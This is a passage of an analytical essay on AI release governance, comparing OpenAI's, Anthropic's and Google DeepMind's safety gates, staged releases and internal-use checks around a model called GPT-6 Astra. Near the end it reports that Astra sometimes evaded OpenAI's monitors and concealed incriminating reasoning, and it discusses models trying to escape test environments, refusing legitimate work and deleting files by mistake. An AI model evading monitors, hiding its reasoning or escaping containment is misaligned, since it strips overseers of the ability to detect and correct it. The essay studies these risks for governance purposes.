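The critics' most serious objection is that OpenAI still hadn't specified its safeguards for the Critical level when Astra arrived. Its framework had left them blank, saying that the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain therefore calls the August measures improvised. OpenAI had to decide what would make Astra safe enough, and whether it had achieved this, in the same four weeks that it was preparing the launch.

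In deliberately hard tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI also had other protections in place, but its announcement gives no pass mark for the tests. Astra would have passed a 90% requirement published in 2025 but failed a 95% one. OpenAI's framework calls for a target for each safeguard, so the company may have had one internally, but outsiders could not check the release decision against a standard set before the result.

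OpenAI could have settled some things in advance, such as how long outside testers would have, who would judge the new safeguards and how many days would pass between that judgement and the launch, because these don't depend on knowing how the model will attack a browser. Detailed safeguards written in April 2025, however, might have been useless by 2026, since nobody knew then exactly what a model like Astra would be able to do.

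OpenAI may also have had too little time to interpret its results. Six days after the launch, it revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain which tests it had built after training and to add more about their limits. It warned that finding no failures in these tests didn't make the model reliable in every setting. Whoever approved the release would have wanted to read that warning first. Companies should correct their documents, and this revision doesn't show that the launch was a mistake.

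The Astra pause is good evidence that a written threshold can make a company stop, but much weaker evidence that the company will wait long enough before restarting, because OpenAI had no equally clear rule for when to restart.

### Who decides, and who can relax the rules?

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed its models' risks adequately and whether to go ahead. The officer is the employee responsible for carrying out the policy.

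| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | The chief executive or a designated person | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| The board's role | It can reverse a decision, and its safety committee can halt a release | It hears of the decision, and has to approve it in some cases |
| Who approves changes to the rules | Company leaders, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

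Requiring a second person's approval makes a release safer only if that person can refuse. Anthropic's officer is responsible for approving deployments, which suggests that she can refuse, but she is an employee, and the chief executive could presumably replace her. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has a similar weakness because company leaders appoint its members and chair.

Anthropic's board and trust have to approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. This extra check applies when a company is most likely to use its rivals as an excuse, but a launch hurried by a funding round or a promised date wouldn't trigger it. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, suggest that Anthropic could require the board's approval for every model above a certain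 level of ability. That would also cover launches rushed by internal deadlines, and leading companies release few enough major models for a board to manage it.

Anthropic can also depart from the safeguards it has described, as long as it tracks and reports any noteworthy changes, generally in its next risk report. These reports come out every three to six months, so if the company dropped a safeguard to meet a launch date, the public might not find out until months after the launch. Requiring advance approval from someone outside the launch team would be a stronger protection. Outside review may also come late, since reviewers get 30 days to comment on some reports but the policy doesn't yet require them to finish before the board sees the report.

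In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its policy commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The change worried Williams and Freund, but they came to see the new policy more favourably. They point out that the old commitment let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival wasn't matching them, and they doubted that it would have paused. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, though it hadn't promised to.

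Williams and Freund also report that one of Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite was a problem that affects any gate. If crossing a threshold leads to expensive safeguards or a pause, the company has an incentive not to admit that a model has crossed it. A team with a launch date might choose an easier test or interpret a borderline score generously. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard helps because an ambiguous score counts against the launch. Letting an outside tester make the judgement would help more, provided the tester had enough time and didn't depend on the company for its next contract.

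OpenAI still has a written promise to halt development at the Critical level, but that promise is voluntary. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls this a weaker document and notes that it omits the promise to stop development, although breaching it could lead to penalties in California. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Both descriptions can be true, and a company in a hurry would risk less by breaking the voluntary promise.

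Google DeepMind organises its rules around "critical capability levels", its name for capability thresholds. METR found that the company's framework had conditions for halting both development and deployment. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced the third version, which the company updated in April 2026. In the 2025 version, a corporate governance body, rather than a single named officer, judged whether the safety case for a model was adequate. A committee is probably harder to rush than one person, but it also makes it harder to say afterwards who was responsible. The committee would be a stronger gate if the company published its members' jobs, so outsiders could see whether the people who wanted the launch date had a vote.

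Who can change the rules matters as much as who applies them, because a company can get a late model through its gate by loosening the conditions. Anthropic requires board approval for rule changes, which is stricter than OpenAI's procedure. However, Anthropic's policy went through five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened it, such as one that let the trust request an outside review. Frequent revision is reasonable in a fast-changing field, but a looser rule shouldn't apply to a model already in testing.

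### Releasing a model in stages

A company can also split the release decision into smaller ones by letting a few people use the model first. OpenAI initially limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. It released the rest of the model to selected organisations, and paying customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

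Suppose a model has a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations. If 1,000 people each have ten conversations with it, the fault will appear once on average, and there is a 63% chance that it will appear at least once. If a million people do the same, it will appear about 1,000 times. Releasing the model to a small group first therefore has a good chance of revealing the fault while it can still do little damage. It also eases the pressure of a launch date, because the company can present the model on the promised day without giving it to everyone.

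However, OpenAI chose its first testers because it trusted them, so they were unlikely to use Astra to attack a hospital. They could discover that it deleted files by mistake or refused legitimate work, but they would reveal much less about how criminals might misuse it. To learn that, the company still needs testers who deliberately try to misuse the model.

The next stage also needs its own gate. A company that tells paying customers they will have a model within days has set itself another internal deadline, and a few days may be too short to notice and investigate a rare fault. OpenAI handled the hacking abilities better by saying it would expand access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", without giving a date. That condition is vague, however, and Forlini reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A numerical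 limit, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers among the first users, would be harder to reinterpret when cybersecurity customers become impatient.

Like the proposed second review of rushed drug approvals, a staged release gives a company the chance to correct a hasty decision, but only if the company can withdraw the model. OpenAI can withdraw Astra because Astra runs on computers OpenAI controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, even a small first stage may be irreversible, because any of the first users could copy them.

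### Gates before internal use

Marius Hobbhahn argues that a model can do harm while the company is still testing it. If so, a gate at launch comes too late. Axios reports that some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training.

OpenAI added an earlier gate for Astra. The model had to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it behaves as its developers intend, before employees could use it. After a period of restricted use, OpenAI made it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. Work that didn't meet the new security rules had to stop until it did.

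But the company has to put a model in a test environment to find out whether it will try to break out, so even this gate can't come first. The earliest gate should apply to the environment itself. Before a dangerous test starts, the company could require that the computers have no route to the internet, that the monitoring works and that somebody on duty can stop the test. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, doubts that this will always be enough, since it is hard for people to contain something much cleverer than they are.

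Monitoring can catch some of what gets through a release gate, but it takes time. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and its staff then have up to 30 minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. Monitoring may also become less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when instructed to, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra broke safety restrictions less often, so the overall risk may still have fallen.

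A company can't put a four-week gate in front of every version of a model, because a model changes continuously during training. Gates make more sense at a few points where the possible harm increases sharply, such as when the model first gets access to the internet, when employees start to use it and when the company begins a much larger training run. OpenAI did this when it held its largest run and first used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards.

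Customers aren't waiting for a training run to begin, so a delay at these early gates causes less embarrassment, but the cost of idle chips still creates pressure to meet the deadline. If a company pays $2 million a day for the computers it has reserved, a two-week wait costs $28 million. These gates are also easier to skip because outsiders never see them.

Company policies help outsiders only a little with this. In METR's comparison from December 2025, eight of the twelve policies had conditions for halting development. The Amazon, Naver and xAI policies had conditions for halting deployment but not development. Anthropic's current policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This helps outsiders judge the decision, but employees may have been using the model for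 weeks by then.

A company can keep its chips from sitting idle during a delay by planning other work for them. When OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments in August, it gave priority to safety and alignment work. A developer that always has such work ready could run it while the main model is held at the gate, and the head of research would have one less reason to ask for an exception.
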